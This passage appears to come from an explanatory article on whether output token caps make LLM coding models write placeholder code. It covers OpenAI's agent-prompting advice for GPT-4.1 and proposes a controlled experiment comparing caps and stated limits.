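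A few sentences in the prompt can evidently also make a model more likely to finish its work when its output cap stays the same. OpenAI recommends reminding agents built on GPT-4.1 to keep going until the problem is solved, look things up instead of guessing, and plan before acting. Together, these three reminders raised the model's score by close to 20% on OpenAI's version of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source projects. Asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4% in OpenAI's experiments, so most of the gain probably came from the other two.

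Training also changed in other ways. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, which often tried to infer what the user meant. A request to "return the complete file" might therefore work better than it used to. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models on several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens. Training caps may have risen over the same period, which would make their effect hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

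### Testing the cap by itself

For a while in 2024, it was unusually easy to isolate the effect of the serving cap by running the same model under two caps. When Anthropic doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cap from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, developers had to opt in by adding a header line to each request, so both caps were available. The 600-line file would fit under the higher cap but not the lower one. If placeholders near the top of the file were equally common under both caps, the serving cap didn't cause them.

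The same test works on a current model if the researcher sets `max_tokens` to 4,096 for half of the requests and 64,000 for the other half. Two details would matter:

- The researcher should count only the placeholders in the first 4,096 tokens of each answer. A longer answer has more places for a placeholder to appear, so counting all of them could make the higher cap look harmful.
- The test needs enough answers. Suppose that the lower cap produced placeholders in 13% of answers and the higher one in 4%, about the same gap as between Aider's two edit formats. The researcher would need around 150 answers at each cap for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

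The server doesn't normally show the model its cap, so the most likely result is no difference. The researcher could make the test more informative by also telling the model in half of the prompts that it has 4,096 tokens, and in the other half that it has 64,000. Combined with the two real caps, this would make four groups. If placeholders depended on the stated limit and not on the real one, the model would be budgeting for the limit it was told.

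Qwen Code serves the same model with two caps, since it retries truncated answers at the model's maximum. But comparing its answers under the two caps wouldn't establish whether the higher one reduces placeholder code. Answers with placeholders usually end normally and so don't trigger a retry, and only requests whose first answer was long enough to be cut off get the higher cap. Qwen could test this by giving a random half of all requests the full limit from the start.
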